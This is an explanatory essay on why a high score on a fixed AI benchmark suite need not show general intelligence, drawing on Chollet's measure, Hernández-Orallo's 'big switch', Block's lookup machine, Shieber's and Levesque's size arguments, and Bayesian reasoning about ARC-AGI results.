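# Why mastering a fixed benchmark suite need not indicate general intelligence

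## What is inferred from mastering a benchmark suite

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some suites test one skill, such as reading handwriting, while others span mathematics, programming, law or games. When a system scores near the maximum on one of the broader suites, people often conclude that it has general intelligence, meaning that it can handle or learn a wide range of tasks, including ones that neither it nor its makers prepared for. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on what else could have produced it.

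### What a suite contains

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a standard dataset with separate training and test examples, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Their simplest example is MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit, and the score is the share of test images identified correctly. Current methods score about 99.87%. MNIST is now saturated, meaning that top systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

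*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out how to finish a level by trying actions and watching what changes. Each game has at least six levels, and a system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people new to the same game. People can solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with a different harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. The second harness preserved the model's internal reasoning from one request to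 the next.

Developers can see some test tasks and not others. The makers of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier suite in the same series, wrote 1,000 puzzles and split them into four sets, as *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains. They published 400 for training and another 400 for researchers to evaluate their own systems. The second 400 are held-out tasks only if the developer chooses not to train on them. The remaining 200 are hidden tasks, which the makers keep from developers. Half of these are fully private. The makers call the other half semi-private because they run them through AI companies' commercial services, where the questions could leak.

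Held-out tasks support a modest, statistically sound inference. If the test examples are independent draws from a single source, and the builders did not use them in making the system, then the average score on enough of them estimates the average score on further examples *from that source*. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out these conditions, which do not cover examples from other sources. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, undermines even this inference. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games but claims saturation of only the public set, partly because two of the models came out after the games did and may have had them in their training data.

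Comparing a system's public and hidden scores gives a rough check for memorised answers. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.11% on public puzzles and 72.9% on semi-private ones, and attributes the gap partly to technical trouble during the official run. With a gap that small, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the system's performance. But Land built the system for this type of puzzle, and both sets contain the same type, so the comparison cannot show any ability beyond it.

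### General intelligence, narrow systems and transfer

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles, Chollet (2019) notes that this definition combines skill at tasks with adaptation to unfamiliar ones. General intelligence requires the adaptation. Chollet calls the demanding form of it developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The term includes developers because a programmer can foresee a situation and prepare the program for it. Hand-written rules, for example, may correctly classify an image that is new to the program only because their author had studied many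 like it.

A narrow system does well only on the tasks its makers built or trained it for, though it can be extremely good at them. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) gives the pocket calculator as an example of a system that is both superhuman and narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, yet Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks they were already general. So breadth and level of performance can vary separately, and an increase in either can raise the average score on a suite.

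ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system might fall well short of this definition and still count as general by Agüera y Arcas's standard.

Transfer is good performance on a kind of task that was not used to build or train the system. A program trained on thousands of handwritten digits would show transfer if it could also sort photographs of shoes by type with no further training, but not if it could only read a 7 written by someone new. General intelligence should produce a lot of transfer, which a score on familiar kinds of task does not measure.

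### From a score to a claim

After Astra's release Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Someone who wanted to defend such a claim from benchmark results could argue as follows:

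1. The system masters suite S.
2. Suite S covers many abilities.
3. Therefore the system is generally intelligent.

Mastering a varied benchmark suite does not imply general intelligence. A program could master a suite of fifty varied tasks by using fifty separate routines, each written by an engineer who had seen the task, and it would have no routine for a fifty-first. Inferring general intelligence requires a further premise, such as "no system masters the suite unless it is generally intelligent". People who agree that the suite is varied and that a system has mastered it can still disagree about that premise.

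Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general pattern in symbols:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

$M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models $F$, $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw from it, and $A$ is whatever else must be true for $I$ to follow. A more abstract $I$ needs a stronger $A$, which evidence could contradict in more ways.

More scores on the same kind of question may not show which description of a model's ability is correct. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why. Every emerald examined so far is green. The word "grue" applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to things first examined after it if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give conflicting predictions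 for the first emerald examined after the date. Correct answers on a legal test likewise fit "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a supplied text" and "recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions give different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a live search for current authority.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities, treating good marks on mathematics questions as a capacity for mathematical reasoning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by contrast, argues that no benchmark defined by a dataset can adequately embody general-purpose ability. Even if that is right, a dataset could provide some evidence of the ability.

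### Proof, evidence and failure

Three claims about mastering a benchmark suite are easy to confuse: that it proves general intelligence, that it is evidence of general intelligence, and that a system that fails to master the suite cannot be generally intelligent.

Mastering a benchmark suite proves general intelligence only if it is impossible to master the suite without general intelligence. Philosophers have examined the parallel claim about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot reliably tell its typed answers from a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the standard counterexample, Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary creature that looks human and runs on a look-up tree with a programmed response to every input at each stage of its life. If Blockhead is possible and has no intelligence, no test of behaviour alone can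 prove intelligence, though some philosophers reject one of those two conditions. The counterexample for a benchmark suite is much simpler, because a list of answers is enough to master a published list of questions.

If mastering a benchmark suite is evidence of general intelligence, it should raise one's confidence that a system has it, perhaps by a great deal, but later facts could lower that confidence again. James Moor read Turing's test this way. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as calling it "an inductive test", one that would give good evidence of intelligence if a machine passed a rigorous version. *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007) describes a philosophical literature in which the conventional wisdom is that passing cannot be sufficient for intelligence, yet refusing to credit a machine that passed a full-fledged test would look like mere orneriness.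 These two attitudes are compatible if the first is about proof and the second about evidence. Similarly, ARC Prize denies that saturating its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark is "proof of achieving AGI" but still counts Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization.

Even if only general systems can pass a test, some general systems might still fail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions intelligent creatures that would fail the Turing test because they do not share our way of life or refuse to play games of pretence. Machines can also score poorly because of the software used to run them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score partly to a harness that did not retain the model's reasoning or compact long conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first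 level of one game, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Although OpenAI was defending its own product, ARC Prize's runs of Astra show a similar gap.

Both mistakes appeared in a November 2026 exchange about the stronger claim of superintelligence, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with the company's model Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no fully autonomous driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Neither the proof nor the lack of autonomous driving settles whether superintelligence has arrived.

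### How much a pass is worth

A pass is strong evidence of general intelligence only if a narrow system would be unlikely to pass. Bayes's theorem turns this into arithmetic. Suppose for simplicity that every system is either general ($G$) or narrow ($N$). Then

$$P(G \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(\text{pass} \mid G)\,P(G) + P(\text{pass} \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

where $P(G)$, the prior, is the probability of generality before the test, and $P(\text{pass} \mid N)$ is the chance that a narrow system passes.

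In an illustrative case, the prior probability that a system is general is 10%, and a general system has a 90% chance of passing. Among 1,000 systems, 100 are general, and 90 of those pass. If narrow systems whose makers prepared for the test pass 60% of the time, 540 of the other 900 pass too. General systems are then 90 of the 630 that pass, so passing raises the probability that a system is general only from 10% to about 14%. If narrow systems pass only 1% of the time, 9 of them pass, and the probability rises to 90 in 99, or about 91%.

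The probability that a system is general after a pass also depends on the prior. The table gives this probability, assuming in every case that a general system has a 90% chance of passing.

| Prior probability of generality | Narrow systems pass 60% of the time | Narrow systems pass 10% of the time | Narrow systems pass 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 14% | 50% | 91% |
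| 50% | 60% | 90% | 99% |

Two people can therefore agree about the score and the test but reach different conclusions because they started with different probabilities that the system is general. The chance that a general system would pass matters much less. In the first example, raising it from 90% to 100% increases the probability that the system is general only from 14% to about 16%.

The 60% and the 1% have to describe the kind of narrow system that might take the test. A calculator would fail nearly every suite, but that failure is irrelevant because nobody submits calculators. If a system's makers knew the tasks and worked on them, the relevant figure is the pass rate of narrow systems whose makers did the same. Such task-specific preparation consists of hand-written knowledge, tools or training data aimed at the tasks of a particular test.

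Running the test again may not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that with enough long sessions and expert participants, the chance of passing the Turing test by luck becomes as small as one likes. But suppose the 60% means that six narrow systems in ten have makers who prepared well enough for them to pass every time. If the general systems are just as consistent, a second pass on the same tasks leaves the probability at 14%. Only different tasks, for which the preparation is useless, would change it.

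Failing the suite also changes the probability that a system is general. In the 1% case, 10 general systems and 891 narrow ones fail, so a failure lowers that probability from 10% to about 1%. If a poor harness means that a general system passes only 30% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 7%.

Most of the argument over benchmarks is about the size of $P(\text{pass} \mid N)$, the probability that a system without general intelligence passes. Chollet and others who think that preparation can stand in for general ability consider this probability high for any suite whose tasks developers know in advance, however many tasks there are. Defenders of breadth reply that it falls towards zero as a suite widens, because nobody could feasibly build enough shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well on a task without the ability it was meant to measure. A third camp complains that critics raise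 their estimate only after a machine has passed, and calls this an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

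## The case that preparation can stand in for general ability

The chance that a narrow system passes a suite depends on what its makers can do beforehand. Chollet's 2019 paper makes the fullest case that they can do enough. He separates skill, which is how well a program performs a given task, from intelligence, which he takes to be the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. His argument has four steps:

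1. Developers who know a task in advance can raise a system's skill at it by building in knowledge of the task or by training the system on more examples.
2. Neither method requires the system to handle anything unfamiliar.
3. So high skill at a task known in advance doesn't show that the system can handle unfamiliar ones.
4. Adding tasks to a suite doesn't change this, as long as the developers know all of them.

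### Built-in knowledge and training data

Chollet imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test puzzle and writes the method as a program. The program solves puzzles of that kind, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. He also counts Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, among the systems that consist entirely of built-in knowledge.

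It is harder to dismiss a program that learned its skill from data, because intelligent creatures also learn. Chollet answers with an example of a very simple learner. A hashtable is a way of storing answers so that a program can look them up quickly. An ordinary hashtable finds an answer only if the input exactly matches a stored one. Chollet's version treats similar inputs alike, so a new input retrieves the answer stored for its nearest neighbour. To play a video game with it, a developer would:

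1. collect so many situations from the game that any new one will closely resemble one of them;
2. store a good action with each situation;
3. have the program find the stored situation nearest to the current one and take the action stored with it.

This program learns, since more data improves its play, and it can handle situations it has never met. But how similar a new situation must be to a stored one for the program to handle it depends only on the rule for measuring similarity, which more data does not change. Chollet concludes that the table could "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data, including any video game.

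Chollet thought that the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked much like a lookup table. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the team video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of practice, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet allowed that later methods based on deep learning might generalize better, though he thought that winning at such games could not demonstrate it. The general argument doesn't depend on his opinion of those systems, because a high score alone can't rule out a lookup table if a lookup table could reach the same score.

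### Whose experience counts

Machine-learning researchers usually test a system on examples kept out of its training data. This measures what Chollet calls system-centric generalization, the ability of a learning system to handle situations it has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Chollet notes that the two are the same if one treats the developer as part of the system.

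If developers train a system on fifty tasks and testers then use new examples of the same fifty, the developers have still prepared it for every task. Chollet calls success on such a test local generalization. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and this is what he means by general intelligence.

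New examples from five hundred known tasks would still test only local generalization, so Chollet says widening a suite in this way "does not produce a qualitatively different kind of evaluation". He makes this criticism of the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of Atari games, and of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two suites of language tasks. Developers knew all the tasks and could practise for them.

### One solver for each task

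The program of fifty separate routines is an example of what José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who studies how to evaluate AI, calls the "big switch" in *AI Evaluation* (2014). For a suite of $N$ tasks, a developer writes solvers $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_N$ and a recognizer $r$, which takes an input $x$ and returns the number of the task it belongs to. The whole program is

$$f(x) = s_{r(x)}(x)$$

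Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a robot that detects whether it is in front of a chessboard or a bridge table and starts the right game-playing program.

He writes the average score of a system $\pi$ on a set of tasks $M$ as

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

where $R(\pi,\mu)$ is the system's result on task $\mu$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over repeated attempts, and $p(\mu)$ is the weight of the task. If results run from 0 to 1 and every solver is perfect, each result is 1. The weights add up to 1, so the score is 1, or 100%, whatever the weights are. Scoring the system by its worst task instead of its average also gives 100%. Fresh examples of the same tasks make no difference if each solver can handle its whole task, as a chess program can play from any legal position.

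The recognizer has no number for task $N+1$, so the program fails at it unless one of the old solvers happens to work. If it fails, its average over fifty old tasks and one new one, equally weighted, falls only to 50/51, or about 98%. Someone who saw only the average would barely notice that the program failed the one task it wasn't built for.

The developer can write a fifty-first solver and bring the score back to 100%, but then the developer has adapted and the program has only gained another solver. Hernández-Orallo thinks it fair to say that such benchmarks evaluate the researchers rather than their systems, since most systems contain what the researchers learned from the benchmark.

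### Why the inference works for people

If a stranger plays chess at a high level, it is reasonable to conclude that the stranger is intelligent. Chollet accepts this inference because people are not born knowing chess and must learn it using abilities with which they could have learned many other things. He locates intelligence in this process of acquiring skill, so a person's high score is evidence of intelligence. A chess program can get its skill from engineers who worked out how a machine should play, so its high score may be evidence of the engineers' intelligence instead.

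In terms of Bayes's theorem, $P(\text{pass} \mid N)$ is low for human chess players and high for machines, because installing a chess engine in a machine is easy, but nobody can install one in a person who has little ability to learn.

Even for people, inferring intelligence from a test score relies on the assumption that they have not practised on the questions. Someone who memorized the answers could score well without being especially intelligent. Developers can violate this assumption much more thoroughly, because they can solve a type of question once and write the method into a program. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, describes a growing number of programs that score well on particular intelligence-test tasks. A chapter in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* argues that testers cannot use human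 tests directly to measure the abilities of AI.

### Evaluating tasks and evaluating abilities

Hernández-Orallo proposes two kinds of evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a specified job, which is enough if nobody wants it to do anything else. A hospital buying a program to read X-rays needs to know how accurately it reads them, and the big switch would be no objection in that case. Ability-oriented evaluation is for systems such as personal assistants and household robots, whose users will give them jobs the designers didn't foresee. It measures reasoning, learning from examples, or some other ability that would help with those jobs.

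An ability is harder to measure because the tester has to infer it from performance on tasks. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to do well at a range of information-processing tasks, and adds that systems without it do worse. So if systems without an ability can do just as well on a test, their scores don't measure that ability. The program with one solver per task shows that a known suite can fail to measure general ability for this reason.

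The distinction follows an old disagreement about the aim of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, described that aim as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. The program of $N$ solvers meets it for all $N$ tasks. John McCarthy, another founder, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Hernández-Orallo rewrites this second aim as making machines do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Chollet presents the line as a paraphrase of McCarthy, but Hernández-Orallo says it goes beyond McCarthy's definition. McCarthy did want general systems, though Chollet notes that he expected to get them through better knowledge bases, a form of built-in knowledge.

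A task can also be new in some respects and familiar in others. In the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005, programs received the rules of a game only when play started, so developers could not easily specialize in one game. Hernández-Orallo observed in 2014 that many of its good players would be helpless at Atari games, and that good Atari players would be helpless in the competition. The competition's developers had prepared their programs for games described in a particular formal language, though not for any particular game. Success on an unseen game in that language was therefore evidence of a wider ability than skill at one game, but it didn't show that a program could handle other kinds of task.

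### Chollet's measure

Since skill can come from preparation, Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires it. Others had already linked intelligence with acquiring skills. Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, for example, define it as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search for solutions to problems. Chollet's contribution is a formula that takes account of how much help the learner had. In simplified form it is

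$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{average}}\;\frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

For each task $T$ in a chosen scope, $GD_T$ is the generalization difficulty, $P_T$ is the system's prior knowledge and $E_T$ is its experience. The full version also weights tasks by their value and the level of skill required, and accounts for the different courses of training a system might go through.

Chollet defines the three quantities with the length of computer programs. Let $H(s)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s \mid t)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it receives $t$ for free. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and $IS$ the learning system before training starts. Then

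$$P_T = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

is the share of the solution that the system has from the beginning. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives at each step of training, added up and divided by $H(Sol)$. Generalization difficulty is

$$GD_T = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS)}{H(Sol)}$$

where $TrainSol$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If that program already works in the test, the difficulty is zero, because the test required nothing beyond what had worked in training.

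Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. The three systems in the table all end up with the same skill at one task.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The slow learner's experience is above 1 because the formula counts information again each time the system receives it without having absorbed it. Built-in knowledge lowers the result by increasing the denominator. It also limits the numerator, because generalization difficulty includes only what the initial system lacks and so can't be much more than $1 - P_T$.

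The program of $N$ solvers contains every solution in the suite. Its prior knowledge is close to 1 and the generalization difficulty is close to 0 on each task, so its intelligence over the suite is close to 0 although its score is 100%. The nearest-neighbour table also has low intelligence by this measure, because its training examples cover the game so densely that whatever works on them also works in the test.

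Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and listing the knowledge a test requires. For the ARC puzzles, this knowledge covers objects and how they behave, goal-directed action, counting with small numbers, and basic geometry. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, and the final test puzzles are hidden. ARC-AGI-3 later extended this approach to games. So the formula has been useful mainly as a guide to designing tests. Chollet does not claim it is the only valid definition of intelligence.

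### How likely is the shortcut?

Chollet says that skill at a task never "demonstrates intelligence" unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. If "demonstrates" means "proves", the program of $N$ solvers supports him. If it means "gives strong evidence of", he needs to show that narrow systems are reasonably likely to pass, not just that a shortcut is possible.

How likely they are to pass depends on how much work the shortcut takes. A small team could write solvers for five board games. If each task took a specialist a year to automate, a suite of 5,000 tasks would take 5,000 years of specialist work, not counting the recognizer. Hernández-Orallo allows that a large set of problems, together with researchers' good faith, somewhat limits the concern about the big switch. Chollet similarly concedes, in defending ARC, that its hundreds of different puzzles make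 hard-coding solutions less likely to be a practical shortcut, *even for the puzzles that developers can see*. This is consistent with his view that widening a suite doesn't change the kind of test, because a shortcut can take more work without becoming impossible. But the amount of work it takes determines how strong a pass is as evidence.

The number of examples the nearest-neighbour table needs grows exponentially with the number of features in a situation. Suppose that ten evenly spaced values are enough to cover each feature. Three features then need 1,000 stored examples, and twenty need $10^{20}$. Many games need far fewer, because most combinations never occur in play, but tasks in the physical world benefit less from this. Chollet cites a driving project in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn to drive by straightforward imitation. So the condition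 of "unlimited data" is hard to meet. A system that does well at a task where no one could collect a dense sample must generalize better than the table, although it may still be far from general.

A system also isn't necessarily narrow just because its developers prepared it for the test, since a generally intelligent system could practise on the suite too. Preparation makes the score weaker evidence in either direction, so judging whether the system is generally intelligent requires other evidence.

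### Where preparation ends and learning begins

With hand-written solvers it is easy to say what counts as preparation. It is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of everything people have written. Suppose such a model does well on a law exam. Its training text may have contained:

- the exam questions and their answers;
- hundreds of older questions with model answers;
- textbooks and court judgments on the same subjects.

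A model's training text may include a law exam's own questions, old exams, or general legal writing. Training on the exam's own questions is contamination, and no one should count the result. Law students learn from general legal writing, so it would be odd to discount a model's score for doing the same. Old exams are hard to classify, because students also work through them. The developers may not have chosen any of this text with the exam in mind, in which case it isn't task-specific preparation, yet the model could have seen nearly every kind of question on the exam.

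Chollet's formula counts all relevant knowledge against the test-taker to the extent that it helps. This is reasonable in a measure of learning efficiency, but an experienced lawyer also gets little credit for answering a question in her own field. The formula can't distinguish a model that has learned some law from one that has only stored enough answers to look as if it had.

It is also hard to decide what counts as knowledge. Chollet wants testers to control for a system's knowledge about the world but not for its ways of learning, which he considers part of intelligence. He admits in a footnote that the boundary between them is subjective, because knowledge makes it easier to acquire skills. A model trained on text may pick up both facts about contracts and general methods for reading an unfamiliar contract, and both end up in the same numerical parameters. If testers subtract everything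 that came from the text, they may subtract the ability they were looking for.

Developer-aware generalization requires a situation that is new to both the system and its developers. This is hard to verify in practice because no developer has read all of a modern training set. Developers can search it for exact copies of a question fairly easily, but it is hard to find every passage that teaches the same method in different words. They may therefore honestly say they have never seen a kind of task that appears many times in the training data.

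ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains how the foundation tries to keep preparation from standing in for general ability. Its tasks avoid language and cultural knowledge, because a task in written English would put a system without extensive training on text at a disadvantage. It holds that when a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that people lack, its score measures how cleverly the developers encoded that knowledge. Limiting the knowledge a task requires makes for a fairer comparison of how people and machines learn something new, but it doesn't help with interpreting a high score in law or medicine, where knowledge is a large part of what people want from the system.

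Chollet's measure is mostly about how much help a system had in learning, which is a different question from how far its abilities extend. A model might need thousands of times more text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet cope well with a new statute or a kind of problem nobody had written about. Its abilities would be general, even though it could fall short of ARC Prize's standard of human learning efficiency.

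## The case that a broad enough suite defeats shortcuts

Preparing for a test gets harder as the range of possible questions grows. Defenders of breadth hold that beyond some point preparation becomes impossible, so a system that still passes must have the ability being tested. Philosophers developed a version of this argument for the Turing test, in which the questioner may type anything.

### Block's lookup machine

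Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), set out to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity and, in his view, no intelligence. It is the machine that controls Blockhead. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A team of programmers with unlimited time could therefore:

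1. list every conversation of up to an hour;
2. keep those in which everything one of the two parties says makes sense;
3. store these in a machine with a simple search routine.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Block suggested that the programmers might keep the replies consistent by choosing the ones his Aunt Bertha would give.

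Block thought a machine that takes its replies from a list written by programmers would have "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the list. But if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine with the results, just as he credits people with their own intelligence even though their parents helped to produce it.

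Block also estimated how long the list would be. The psychologist George Miller had put the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences at about $10^{30}$. Block assumed, arbitrarily, as he admitted, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. That gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition, and a single conceivable exception refutes a definition. He also speculated that if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, the machine could fit inside a human head.

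This reply works against the claim that passing *proves* intelligence. It is much weaker against the claim that passing is evidence of intelligence, because a machine that nobody can build adds nothing to $P(\text{pass} \mid N)$, the chance that a narrow system passes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing in a similar way, arguing that he only needed to claim that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his test think, not that this holds in every possible world.

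### How long a table could last

McDermott tried to make the table as small as he reasonably could. He limited each of the judge's messages to 500 characters and 85 words, with little punctuation and, apart from a few made-up words, only the 10,000 most common words. By his rough estimate, this still allows $3.3 \times 10^{367}$ different messages. The observable universe contains about $2 \times 10^{185}$ Planck volumes (cubes some $10^{-35}$ metres across), so a table with one entry in each would not cover even the judge's first message. McDermott puts the table for a conversation of fifty exchanges at about $10^{17{,}500}$ entries. His figures actually multiply out to $10^{18{,}350}$, but either number makes the table impossible.

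Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, fixes the amount of storage instead and calculates how long a test the machine could pass. Suppose that conversation carries $\beta$ bits of information per second. After $t$ seconds there are about $2^{\beta t}$ possible conversations, so a machine that stores $B$ bits can cover them only as long as

$$t \le \frac{\log_2 B}{\beta}$$

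Shieber assumes 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word, which makes $\beta$ about 16.7. A machine the size of the universe with one bit in every Planck volume would last 36.6 seconds. But signals would take billions of years to cross it, so he limits its radius to the distance light can travel during the test, which reduces the time to 27 seconds. Under a stricter physical limit, where storage depends on a region's surface area instead of its volume, the time is about 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than 6 seconds.

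A bigger machine hardly helps, because every extra second of conversation multiplies the storage required by about 100,000. If the universe were ten times older, and correspondingly larger, the 36.6 seconds would become 37.2.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws a general lesson from this kind of growth in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Since a table can cover every conversation up to any fixed length, he argues, we learn little from the fact that a program *could* pass. We should instead ask how much memory and time the program needs as conversations get longer. A table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, but a person doesn't need a larger brain to talk for another hour.

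Block had considered adding a condition of this kind to the definition, so that a machine would count as intelligent only if it avoided exponential growth. He objected that the definition would then depend on what happens inside the machine, which was his own point. Shieber's earlier paper, *The Turing test as interactive proof*, grants this but argues that a test of behaviour can still reveal what happens inside. If no physically possible machine could store enough conversations, a machine that keeps passing must be doing something other than looking up replies. The paper claims only that Block's objection fails, and allows that another argument against the Turing test may succeed.

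### Adding twenty numbers

Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) responds to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following instructions in a book. Because it is hard to say exactly what a good conversation requires, Levesque uses a simpler skill, addition. The person in his version of the room cannot add but has to return the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers that people hand in.

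Levesque's Book A is a table of answers. It has ten billion chapters, one for every possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for every possible second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person finds the right place and copies out the sum, without doing any adding. The number of entries is

$$(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$$

A common estimate for the observable universe is around $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to hold $10^{120}$ entries. Even with the $10^{100}$ atoms that Levesque allows, each would have to hold $10^{100}$ entries. A partial table of $10^{20}$ entries, which he considered about the limit of what anyone could build at the time, would have a one in $10^{180}$ chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list.

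Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures. The person adds the right-hand column, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and moves left. The twenty digits in a column add up to at most 180, and the carry is never more than 19, so the running total never needs more than three digits. Levesque says someone who memorized this book would know how to add, even if they never realized that the symbols stood for numbers.

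Book B also contains memorized answers, so the use of a table can't be what separates the two books. Levesque illustrates this with an imagined device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which takes $10^{20}$ entries. Someone who uses it once to add two numbers is only looking up an answer, but someone who uses it repeatedly to work through a list of twenty, keeping track of the carries, is adding in an unusual way. Levesque says that a person with Book B can add because a small change, perhaps one more page, would make the book work for lists of any length, while Book A can't be extended this way.

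A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence when the list is longer. A person given two numbers may have looked up the sum, but there is no plausible way to get random lists of twenty right except by taking the numbers apart and adding the pieces. Levesque then uses this argument against Searle. If nobody can fake a task with a 200-character question and a 12-character answer, he sees no reason to think that an unrestricted conversation in Chinese would be easier to fake.

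### What the size argument leaves open

Book B gives the right answer to all $10^{200}$ questions and can do nothing else. This is no problem for Levesque, who was asking whether the person can add. But a test for general intelligence must exclude short specialized programs as well as tables, and the size argument excludes only the tables.

Levesque's test has $10^{200}$ possible questions, but they are all of one kind. A suite of fifty kinds, each with that many questions, would be too large for any table, but fifty pamphlets would be enough to pass it. A table grows exponentially as the questions get longer, whereas a collection of pamphlets grows only in proportion to the number of kinds, so even five thousand pamphlets would fit easily on a computer.

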